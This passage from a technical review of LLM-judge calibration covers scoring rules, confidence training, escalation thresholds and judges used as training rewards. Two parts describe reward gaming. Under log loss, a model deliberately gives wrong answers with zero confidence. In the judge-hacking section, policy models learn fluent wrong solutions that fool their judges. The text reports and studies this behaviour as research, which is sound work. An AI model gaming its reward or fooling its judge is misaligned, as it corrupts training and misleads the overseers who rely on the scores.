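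Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss brings the problem back, because log loss has no upper limit. If a model has probability *p* of being correct and reports that as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is below 0 unless *p* exceeds about 0.65. On harder questions, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which has a reward of 0. In a toy task that involved predicting random draws, the model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. It didn't do this on real questions, but its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

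Whether a plain Brier reward is safe for a judge depends on what the judge reports. If it reports the probability that a supplied answer is correct, as in *Judging with Confidence*, the reward is safe because the judge can't change whether that answer is correct. If it reports a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, choosing the wrong verdict with 0.2 confidence has the same expected Brier score as choosing the right one with 0.8 confidence. The combined reward favors the right verdict, giving it an expected 0.64 compared with 0.04 for the wrong one.

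### What RLCR gained

The published figures allow rough estimates of reliability and resolution. The reliability term is at least the square of the ECE, and equals that square when the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every confidence level. The uncertainty term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), as for any model that rates its own answers. The last two columns below give these estimates for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

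| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| The same, then a Brier reward on the confidence text only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model as confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

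The model trained only for correctness gave about 100% confidence for every answer. Replacing each of those confidences with 63%, its overall accuracy, would have lowered its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23. RLCR reached 0.21. Most of the improvement is therefore in reliability, and a constant confidence could have achieved it. The training also added the ability to tell some right answers from wrong ones, which the original confidences lacked entirely.

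Training the confidence text alone did not affect accuracy, because it left the answers unchanged. It lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.08, but resolution stayed near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point for this training.

On mathematics, RLCR's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the classifier's did, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.78. A short round of supervised training before RLCR, on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, closed the gap but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of that loss came from the model putting stray numbers where its answer belonged, and adding one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

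### Does the training carry over?

A fine-tuned judge will often face questions unlike those in its training. Averaged over six other datasets, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for the model trained only for correctness. Both are improvements, but an average calibration error of 21 points is still large. On one of the six datasets, a test of common sense, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it was always confident and was right about 90% of the time.

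Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically. They asked a model each training question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the commonest answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state the resulting figure. If nine replies in ten agree, and such answers are right 60% of the time, the target is 0.6. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three subjects together:

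| Test questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (in training) | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| School mathematics (in training) | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| Trivia (in training) | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

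Accuracy on the familiar subjects rose by one point, which is within sampling error, so better answers don't explain the gains. On the new subjects, ranking improved every time but calibration got worse once. Corrections fitted afterwards have the same weakness. How often a judge is right at a given level of doubt depends on the subject, but the signs of doubt seem to transfer better to new subjects.

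In one ablation, Steyvers and colleagues skipped the look-up and trained the model to state the raw share of agreeing replies. Its AUROC was about the same, but its ECE on the familiar subjects was between 0.23 and 0.40 instead of at most 0.08. The look-up, which is a post-hoc correction applied to the training targets, therefore improved only reliability. The better ranking came from learning to predict, in one reply, how much ten replies would agree.

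They also tried to make the model's confidence values less coarse by adding a little random noise to the targets. This raised the number of distinct confidence values the model used on trivia from 12 to 81, but neither AUROC nor ECE improved measurably, so the added values carried no more information.

Training a model to rate its confidence in one answer did not help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on that choice did not improve its ratings. Training on both tasks further improved the ratings of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on new subjects, but it made Llama worse at the comparison than training on comparison alone. Comparing two answers, as a judge does, is a somewhat different problem from comparing two questions, but it would still be unwise to assume that training a judge on single answers improves its calibration in debates.

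### When the old numbers survive training

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. They argue that a model that starts out this way is hard to correct through training.

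The argument is short. Suppose a model writes confidence *c* with probability π(*c*). The push that training gives to *c* is

π(*c*) × (expected reward for *c* − average expected reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model gives its confidence as 0.95 in 98% of its replies and 0.30 in the other 2%. Under a Brier reward, 0.30 is far better, with an expected penalty of 0.21 instead of 0.63. But training pushes the model towards 0.30 with a strength of only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, thirteen times as strong. In practice, training compares a handful of replies to each question, and with eight replies there is an 85% chance that none of them contains 0.30.

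After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still behaved much as this predicts. It solved 91% of problems on one mathematics test and 52% on a harder one, yet its average confidence was only about ten points lower on the harder test. During training with three reinforcement learning methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from about 0.72 to about 0.66.

That last result doesn't match the paper's final tests, where RLCR raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, possibly because these training runs discarded questions the model always got right or always got wrong, leaving questions that are harder to rank. The failure isn't inevitable either, since Damani and colleagues' base model also started with an average confidence of about 93% but used the whole range after RLCR. A third of its training questions lacked all the evidence needed to answer them and another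 third lacked half of it, which may have made low confidence easier to discover.

The remedy, called CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets the target

0.5 × (share of the 50 replies that were right) + 0.5 × *y*.

A right answer to a question that the model solves 40% of the time gets 0.7, and a wrong one gets 0.2. Wang and colleagues then select equal numbers of replies for every target value, so that the model practises writing low and middling confidences as often as high ones. It learns the confidence from all the selected replies, but learns the reasoning only from those with right answers. These are averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds:

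| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Starting with CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, on both groups of tests. With DCPO, the Brier score on the harder mathematics test fell from 0.317 to 0.205, while accuracy stayed at 51%. By the same rough split as before, about 0.077 of the drop came from better reliability and 0.035 from better resolution, so CalibSFT did more than lower the confidence scores across the board.

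CalibSFT is less useful on its own. Outside mathematics it improved calibration but made ranking worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves 95% of the time, it raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.31 by leaving the model underconfident, with an average confidence of about 64%. The balanced selection probably caused this by teaching the model that low confidences are as common as high ones. Applying RLCR afterwards brought the ECE back to 0.03.

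## Do better calibrated judges make better decisions?

Correction and fine-tuning can make a judge's probabilities much more accurate, but this helps an overseer only if it changes a decision. Whether it does depends on how the overseer turns probabilities into actions.

### Choosing an action from the costs

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs *a*, rejecting a correct one costs *b*, and escalating costs *r*. If *p* is the true chance that the answer is correct, the expected costs are:

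| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | *a*(1 − *p*) |
| Reject | *bp* |
| Escalate | *r* |

The overseer minimizes expected loss by accepting when *p* is at least 1 − *r*/*a*, rejecting when *p* is at most *r*/*b*, and escalating in between. If the loss from a review, *r*, is more than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), escalating is never the best option, and the overseer should accept whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001) for thresholds based on losses like these.

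If letting a dangerous command run is 100 times as bad as asking the user, and blocking a safe command is five times as bad as asking, the gate should allow commands with a *p* of 0.99 or more, block those at 0.2 or less, and ask about the rest.

The review cost *r* has to include the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. The testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands, so mistakes could easily make up most of *r*.

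### The four judges

Let either kind of error cost 1 and a perfect review cost 0.1. The overseer should then accept at 0.9 or above, reject at 0.1 or below, and escalate everything else. These are the costs per case for the four judges from the earlier example:

| Judge | What its numbers lead to | Cost | Cost with tuned thresholds | Cost if a review costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Act on all 100 verdicts | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
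| Softened | Escalate all 100 cases | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Base-rate | Escalate all 100 cases | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Discerning | Act on 50, escalate 50 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The extreme judge is always 95% confident, so an overseer who trusts its confidence never asks for a review and accepts 20 errors in 100 cases. The softened judge is never more than 80% confident, so the overseer sends every case to review. The discerning judge makes two errors on the 50 cases where it is nearly sure, which adds 0.02 to the average loss over all 100 cases, and reviewing the other 50 adds 0.05.

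Softening halves the loss only for an overseer who trusts the stated numbers. An overseer with labelled cases would notice that the extreme judge's 0.95 corresponds to an actual rate of 80%, raise the threshold above 0.95, and also reduce the loss to 0.10. The softened judge is also no more useful here than the base-rate judge, because a person reviews everything in both cases.

At a review cost of 0.3, the thresholds move to 0.7 and 0.3. Both 0.95 and 0.8 are above 0.7, so the extreme and softened judges lead to the same decisions. Overconfidence leads the extreme judge's overseer to worse decisions only when the review cost is between 0.05 and 0.2. Below that range even 0.95 is too low to act on, and above it acting is the right choice anyway.

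### When calibration changes a decision

Better calibration therefore reduces losses when two conditions hold. The overseer must set thresholds based on the losses from wrong decisions and apply them to the stated probabilities, and the stated probability and the true frequency must fall on opposite sides of a threshold. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example that meets only the first condition. A forecaster states a 0.4 probability of rain when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The forecaster's ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing from the miscalibration.

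When either condition fails, resolution determines which judge leads to better decisions. The overconfident judge described earlier sorts answers as the discerning judge does but gives the four groups 0.99, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01. If each review adds a loss of 0.12, an overseer who trusts those numbers acts on every verdict, for an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the softened judge. With tuned thresholds, the overconfident judge's average loss falls to 0.08, because the overseer can send just its two middle groups to review but can't split the softened judge's groups this way.

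Tuning a threshold and fitting a correction both need labelled cases. The correction is more useful when the relative seriousness of different errors changes, or when several people who weigh those errors differently use the same judge, because calibrated probabilities work with any threshold. A threshold tuned for one weighting of errors would have to be retuned for another.

### Proper scores as averages over decisions

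The Brier score and log loss both average the losses from such decisions over different thresholds, using weights that can be calculated. Suppose there is no review, accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of *c*, and rejecting a correct one incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. The best threshold is then *c*. Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted sum of these losses over all values of *c* from 0 to 1. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) compares this result to writing a signal as a sum of simple waves.

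*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score this way in a few lines. If the answer is wrong, a judge that says *p* causes a wrong acceptance at every threshold below *p*. If it is correct, the judge causes a wrong rejection at every threshold above *p*. Giving every threshold a weight of 2 yields

∫₀ᵖ 2*c* d*c* = *p*² for a wrong answer, and ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)² for a correct one.

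The same calculation with the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) gives −ln(1 − *p*) and −ln *p*, which is log loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that this weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. It is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so log loss gives the higher threshold about 25 times as much weight, while the Brier score weights the two equally.

The same scheme covers escalation. When an error costs 1 and a review costs *r*, the total cost is exactly the sum of the costs at the thresholds *r* and 1 − *r*. The Brier score is therefore the average cost per case when the review cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. For example, the softened judge's cost per case is *r* when *r* is below 0.2 and 0.2 when *r* is higher, which averages to 0.16, its Brier score.

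The extreme judge's reliability term of 0.0225 comes entirely from review costs between 0.05 and 0.2, so an overseer with a review cost of 0.3 could ignore it.

One judge is at least as good as another on every proper score only if it is at least as good at every threshold. Delong and Wüthrich set out this result using *Murphy curves*, which plot cost against threshold. The softened judge is at least as good as the extreme judge at every threshold. But the overconfident judge with four groups has a lower cost than the softened judge at a review cost of 0.05 (0.045 against 0.05) and a higher cost at 0.12. The two scores can then disagree about which judge is better, and the overseer has to know the costs to choose between them.

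AUROC can also be read as an average over decisions with different costs. According to work by Hand, discussed both by Delong and Wüthrich and in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the weights on those costs depend on the scores of the classifier being tested. Comparing two judges by AUROC therefore means weighting the costs differently for each judge.

Someone who knows roughly which thresholds matter can design a score around them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights proportional to *c*^(α−1) × (1 − *c*)^(β−1), where α and β set which thresholds count most. It proposes α = 2 and β = 4 as one option, in a discussion of agents whose overconfidence delays a handover to a person. But with the costs defined here, that choice puts 81% of the weight on thresholds below 0.5. When an agent fails, the score penalizes a claim of certain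 success less than 2% more than a claim of an 80% chance. A gate that accepts only above 0.9 needs a score that puts its weight on thresholds around 0.9.

### Calibration measures for decision makers

A company that provides a judge to many customers can't know all their costs. Hu and Wu therefore measure calibration by the worst case. For one decision, they calculate how much better the user would have done with recalibrated probabilities. Their *calibration decision loss* is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

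ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

For the extreme judge, these limits are 0.0225 and 0.30. The true value is at least 0.15, because in escalation decisions alone, overconfidence increases the loss by almost that much when the penalty for a review is just over 0.05.

The measure is hard to estimate because recalibration always looks perfect on a sample in which every probability is different. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecaster's true loss is zero, but the loss measured on a sample of any size is at least 1/9.

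In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) name two requirements for a calibration measure. It is *actionable* if a low value guarantees small losses from decisions, and *testable* if it can be estimated from a limited sample. They argue that ECE is actionable but often not testable, and propose cutoff calibration error, which measures calibration over intervals of probability and meets both requirements. Chatterjee and Barber prove that their own measure, which doesn't use bins, is also actionable and testable.

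Bairaktari and colleagues object that cutoff calibration error protects only against mistakes that could be fixed by applying an increasing function to the judge's probabilities. Temperature scaling is such a function, so plain overconfidence is covered, but a judge that is right more often when it reports 0.6 than when it reports 0.8 is not. Their own measure also covers such judges, if users round the probabilities before acting on them. Binned ECE offers a similar guarantee, but its estimation error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows.

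This difficulty is much smaller for a judge that writes its confidence as text, because it uses so few values that many cases share each one. An overseer with a single known set of losses doesn't need to consider the worst case, and can answer the question directly by adding up the losses from the judge's decisions on labelled cases.

### Corrected scores, unimproved decisions

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, the cross-domain audit, tested how correcting judges' scores affects decisions. An answer was accepted if the judge's score was at least 0.5; otherwise the judge abstained, which counted as a loss of 0.5. For each of 64 combinations of judge and domain, the researchers fitted Platt scaling on all the other domains together and applied it to the remaining one. The average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The correction had pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers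 accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

These figures are not quite consistent. A threshold of 0.5 is right if accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 1. The average loss could then be at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685, even if every accepted answer were wrong. Either errors carry a loss greater than 1 or one of the figures is mistaken. Abstaining every time would have given a loss of 0.5, so the judges were not worth using under this rule even before the correction.

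The result is a reason to be wary of corrections fitted on another domain, more than of calibration itself. In the audit's main test, Platt scaling fitted on one other domain lowered the average ECE only from 0.393 to 0.371, so the corrected judges were still badly calibrated in the new domain. With a fixed threshold, that remaining error led directly to bad decisions.

Some decisions involve no threshold. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes several responses and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as the judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would find acceptable, but selecting by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over choosing at random.

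This is because differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Both the scores and the labels were often higher for all the responses to one prompt than for all the responses to another, which doesn't help to choose among four responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.27, and most pairs had equal scores.

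An increasing correction to a judge's scores can't improve its choice of the best response, because the highest score stays the highest. Isotonic regression moved the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly only from 66.3% to 66.5%. A more flexible correction that also used other features of the responses lowered it to 58.8%. Across five judges, isotonic regression raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the selections almost unchanged.

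Asking the judge to compare responses helped much more. On 7,000 pairs, the judge achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement when it scored each response separately and 61.2% when it was asked which response was better. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both figures. The advantage did not carry over to a stricter test with four responses, where GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% when it compared all six possible pairs and 26.2% when it scored responses separately, on 100 prompts. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons (68.6% against 79.8%), though on only 40 prompts.

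### Leaving the decision to the model

An overseer could state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models answering questions themselves. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned 0. Answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above

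λ / (1 + λ),

which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence, and the scores of all ten models improved. With penalties of 10 or more, scores scaled by penalty size rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. The practical lesson is to ask a judge for a probability and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold.

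However, all ten models still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Calibration was the problem here. Gemini was better than GPT-5-nano at giving right answers and at giving them more confidence than wrong ones, as measured by accuracy after discarding the least confident answers. But its average confidence was 89%, compared with 51% for nano, so the formula let it answer far too often, and it scored below nano's −0.004. When thresholds are calculated from the penalties for errors and not tuned, an overconfident model can score lower than a less able one with lower confidence.

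Trusting the overconfident GPT-5 token probabilities that Landesberg measured would also lead to poor decisions. In one group of judgments, the probabilities averaged 0.98, but only 61% of the judgments were right. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1, acting on that group without review gives an average loss of 0.39 per case, almost four times the loss from a review.

### Escalation that works

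The best recent evidence for escalation comes from Li and colleagues, who tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. In their system, JEV judges every pair of responses in both orders, and the system sends a pair to GPT-6 when JEV's average confidence is below a threshold.

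They chose the threshold on a small set of labelled pairs and froze it before looking at the test results. For the last two rows below, they ran the system live on new kinds of pairs and used 100 labels to set each threshold.

| Test pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
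| JudgeBench (270) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE correctness (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On RewardBench, the combination beat GPT-6 alone because the two judges make different errors and most of JEV's errors were in cases where its confidence was low. Across the first two rows, the 31.5% of pairs that were escalated contained 85% of JEV's errors.

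If each error costs $1 and JEV's fee is negligible, the JudgeBench figures make the combination the cheapest option when a GPT-6 judgment costs between about $0.02 and $0.17. On RewardBench, where GPT-6 is no more accurate than JEV overall, escalating is cheaper than using JEV alone only when a GPT-6 judgment costs less than about $0.04. The value of escalating a case depends on how much more accurate the second judge is on that case, and the first judge's confidence is only a rough indication of this.

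This success depends more on ranking than on calibration. Li and colleagues tuned the threshold on labelled pairs, so they would have escalated the same pairs if they had rescaled the confidence and moved the threshold to match. Temperature scaling improved JEV's log loss on one task and worsened it on two. Other cheap judges were less useful in JEV's place because their confidence was worse at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the tuned threshold accepted only 8% of JudgeBench verdicts, compared with 35% for JEV.

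Tuning the threshold can also reduce accuracy. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the second judge instead, tuning set the threshold at 0.7, and the combination scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used for tuning were from JudgeBench. Li and colleagues now recommend a stricter rule, which they used in the live test. It accepts a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss in accuracy, allowing for the small number of labels, is within two points.

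JEV also shows that a confidence threshold can fail when it is moved to a new task. On general responses with no reference text to check them against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so no threshold could separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A calibrated judge would still have been safer, because its confidence would have been about 0.54 on every case and a threshold of 0.9 would have sent them all to review. The reviewer would have had to be a person, since GPT-5.4 was right only 56% of the time on the same cases.

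A threshold can come with a formal guarantee even if the judge is poorly calibrated. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues that starts with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. At each step, the method uses labelled cases to calculate an upper limit on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. To show with 95% confidence that disagreement is below 5%, the method needs at least 59 accepted cases with no disagreements.

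The procedure assumes that the judge agrees with people more often when its confidence is higher, though it doesn't use the confidence values as probabilities. Jin and colleagues found that this assumption didn't always hold for GPT-4, so they trained a small network to rank the cases where the judge agrees with people above the cases where it doesn't. The network's input is the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example preferences. Across several datasets and judges, the new ranking met the target level of agreement more often. The network can help here because, unlike a correction to a single score, it can change the order of the cases.

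### Errors that differ in cost

The rule at the start of this section assumes that every wrong acceptance costs the same. When errors differ in cost, the value of a perfect review is

chance that the judge is wrong × loss if it is wrong.

A 2% chance of deleting a company's database may deserve review more than a 40% chance of a badly formatted table. Landesberg calls the ability to identify which doubts matter *value-of-information calibration*. A judge can lack this ability even if it can identify which of its verdicts are doubtful.

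In the best-of-n experiment, the gap between the two highest scores was almost useless for choosing which prompts to send to a better judge, because its correlation with the benefit of a review was 0.01 over 500 prompts. Landesberg then asked GPT-5 for a 95% confidence interval around each score, and the interval's width had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit. Wide intervals were only slightly more common where the judge had chosen wrongly, but they were a better sign of how much worse a wrong choice would be than the right one.

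The intervals were poorly calibrated, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but they still improved decisions. When reviewers could check a quarter of the prompts, checking those with the widest intervals gave the selected responses an average quality of 0.808, compared with 0.798 when the prompts were picked at random. Perfect choices would have raised the average to 0.836.

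## Does calibration matter when the judge's score is a training reward?

A model that trains on a judge's wrong verdict learns to repeat the mistake, whereas an overseer who acts on the verdict bears the consequences only once. The judge's scores therefore change the cases that the judge will see next.

This can ruin the calibration of a judge that never changes. Suppose that a model gets two questions equally often. It answers the first correctly 80% of the time. It can't solve the second, but 20% of its answers to it look correct to the judge. Its other answers to both questions are obviously wrong. The judge gives 0 to the obviously wrong answers and 0.8 to the rest, and it is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. If training continues until the model gives only high-scoring answers, the figures become:

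| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Model's accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Correct answers among those scored 0.8 | 80% | 50% |
| Judge's AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The reward has doubled, the model has improved only slightly, and the judge is now 30 points overconfident. Lowering every score of 0.8 to 0.5 would restore the judge's calibration, but the model would learn nothing more, because right and wrong answers would still receive the same reward.

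### Calibrated at the start, fooled by the end

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed something similar in real training runs. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned school mathematics from the scores of eight judges, in 12 combinations. Before each run, Wang fitted Platt scaling to the judge's scores on the starting models' own answers, then set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct ones. These are five of the results for the smaller model:

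| Judge | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy on new problems, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, every step was right except the last, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still gave the solution a score of 0.82.

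Wang also trained both models on the answer key, which raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but hardly changed the smaller model's. The judges therefore can't be the only reason the smaller model failed to improve, but the collapses can be attributed to them.

All the judges went through the same calibration step, so that step can't explain why some held up better than others, but their ability to rank answers might. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between a judge's starting AUROC and how badly training fooled it was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The true interval is wider because the combinations share judges and models. AUROC also doesn't fully explain the differences, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the Llama judge started with almost the same AUROC but ended ten points apart.

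Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the problem is structural. Training a model on its own verdicts assumes that a verdict on a displayed answer reliably tracks whether the answer is correct, and Zhou finds that it does not.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Wang used a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. The quantity that drives learning is the *advantage*,

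*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers to one question, two correct and two wrong. A sound judge scores each correct answer 0.7 and each wrong answer 0.3. A second judge is too generous on this question and scores every answer 0.2 higher. A third agrees with the sound judge except that it scores one wrong answer 0.9, which is 0.6 too high.

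| Answer | Sound judge: score, advantage | Shared error: score, advantage | Single error: score, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7, +0.20 | 0.9, +0.20 | 0.7, +0.05 |
| Correct | 0.7, +0.20 | 0.9, +0.20 | 0.7, +0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.3, −0.20 | 0.5, −0.20 | 0.3, −0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.3, −0.20 | 0.5, −0.20 | 0.9, +0.25 |

Subtracting the average removes the second judge's error, so the model learns exactly what it would have learned from the sound judge's scores. The third judge's scores are closer to the sound judge's on average (0.15 away, compared with 0.20 for the second judge's), but they push the model hardest towards a wrong answer.

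This makes some calibration errors harmless in training. The extreme judge from the four-judge example gives 0.95 and 0.05 where the softened judge gives 0.8 and 0.2. In any group of answers, the extreme judge's advantages are 1.5 times as large, which is much like using a higher learning rate. Many versions of GRPO, including Wang's, also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the two judges' training signals identical. With that division, the correction that lowered the extreme judge's Brier score by 0.0225 would have no effect on training. The discerning judge's extra resolution would still help, because it separates answers that the other two score equally.

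Calibration still matters when a score has to mean the same thing on different questions. If scores are not divided by their spread on each question, a judge that gives two answers 0.6 and 0.4 because it is unsure moves the model a third as far as one that gives 0.8 and 0.2. Unreliable verdicts therefore do less damage when the judge's scores reflect its doubt, while a judge that is overconfident on one subject gives that subject too much influence on training. Scale also matters if the developer adds other terms to the reward, such as a penalty for length, because the scale of the judge's scores then affects the trade-off between correctness and length.

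### A test with calibration measured during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked how well calibrated a judge was on a model's answers while the model was being trained on the judge's scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled eight answers and subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, without dividing by the standard deviation.

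Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, built the judge, which has about 26 billion parameters. It reads a problem and an answer, and a separate output layer trained to make choices gives the probability that the answer is correct. For the comparison judge, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same underlying model and prompt but read its token probabilities instead. They showed both judges the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and adjusted both judges' probabilities with Platt scaling fitted on the same 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. MATH500 contains 500 problems that the model did not train on.

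| Reward | ECE during training | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | – | 72.8% |
| Judge, token probability | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Judge, trained output layer | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | – | 76.9% |

Training on the better judge's scores improved the model about as much as training on the answer key did, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. The random reward barely helped, so the improvement came from the judge's scores and not just from running reinforcement learning.

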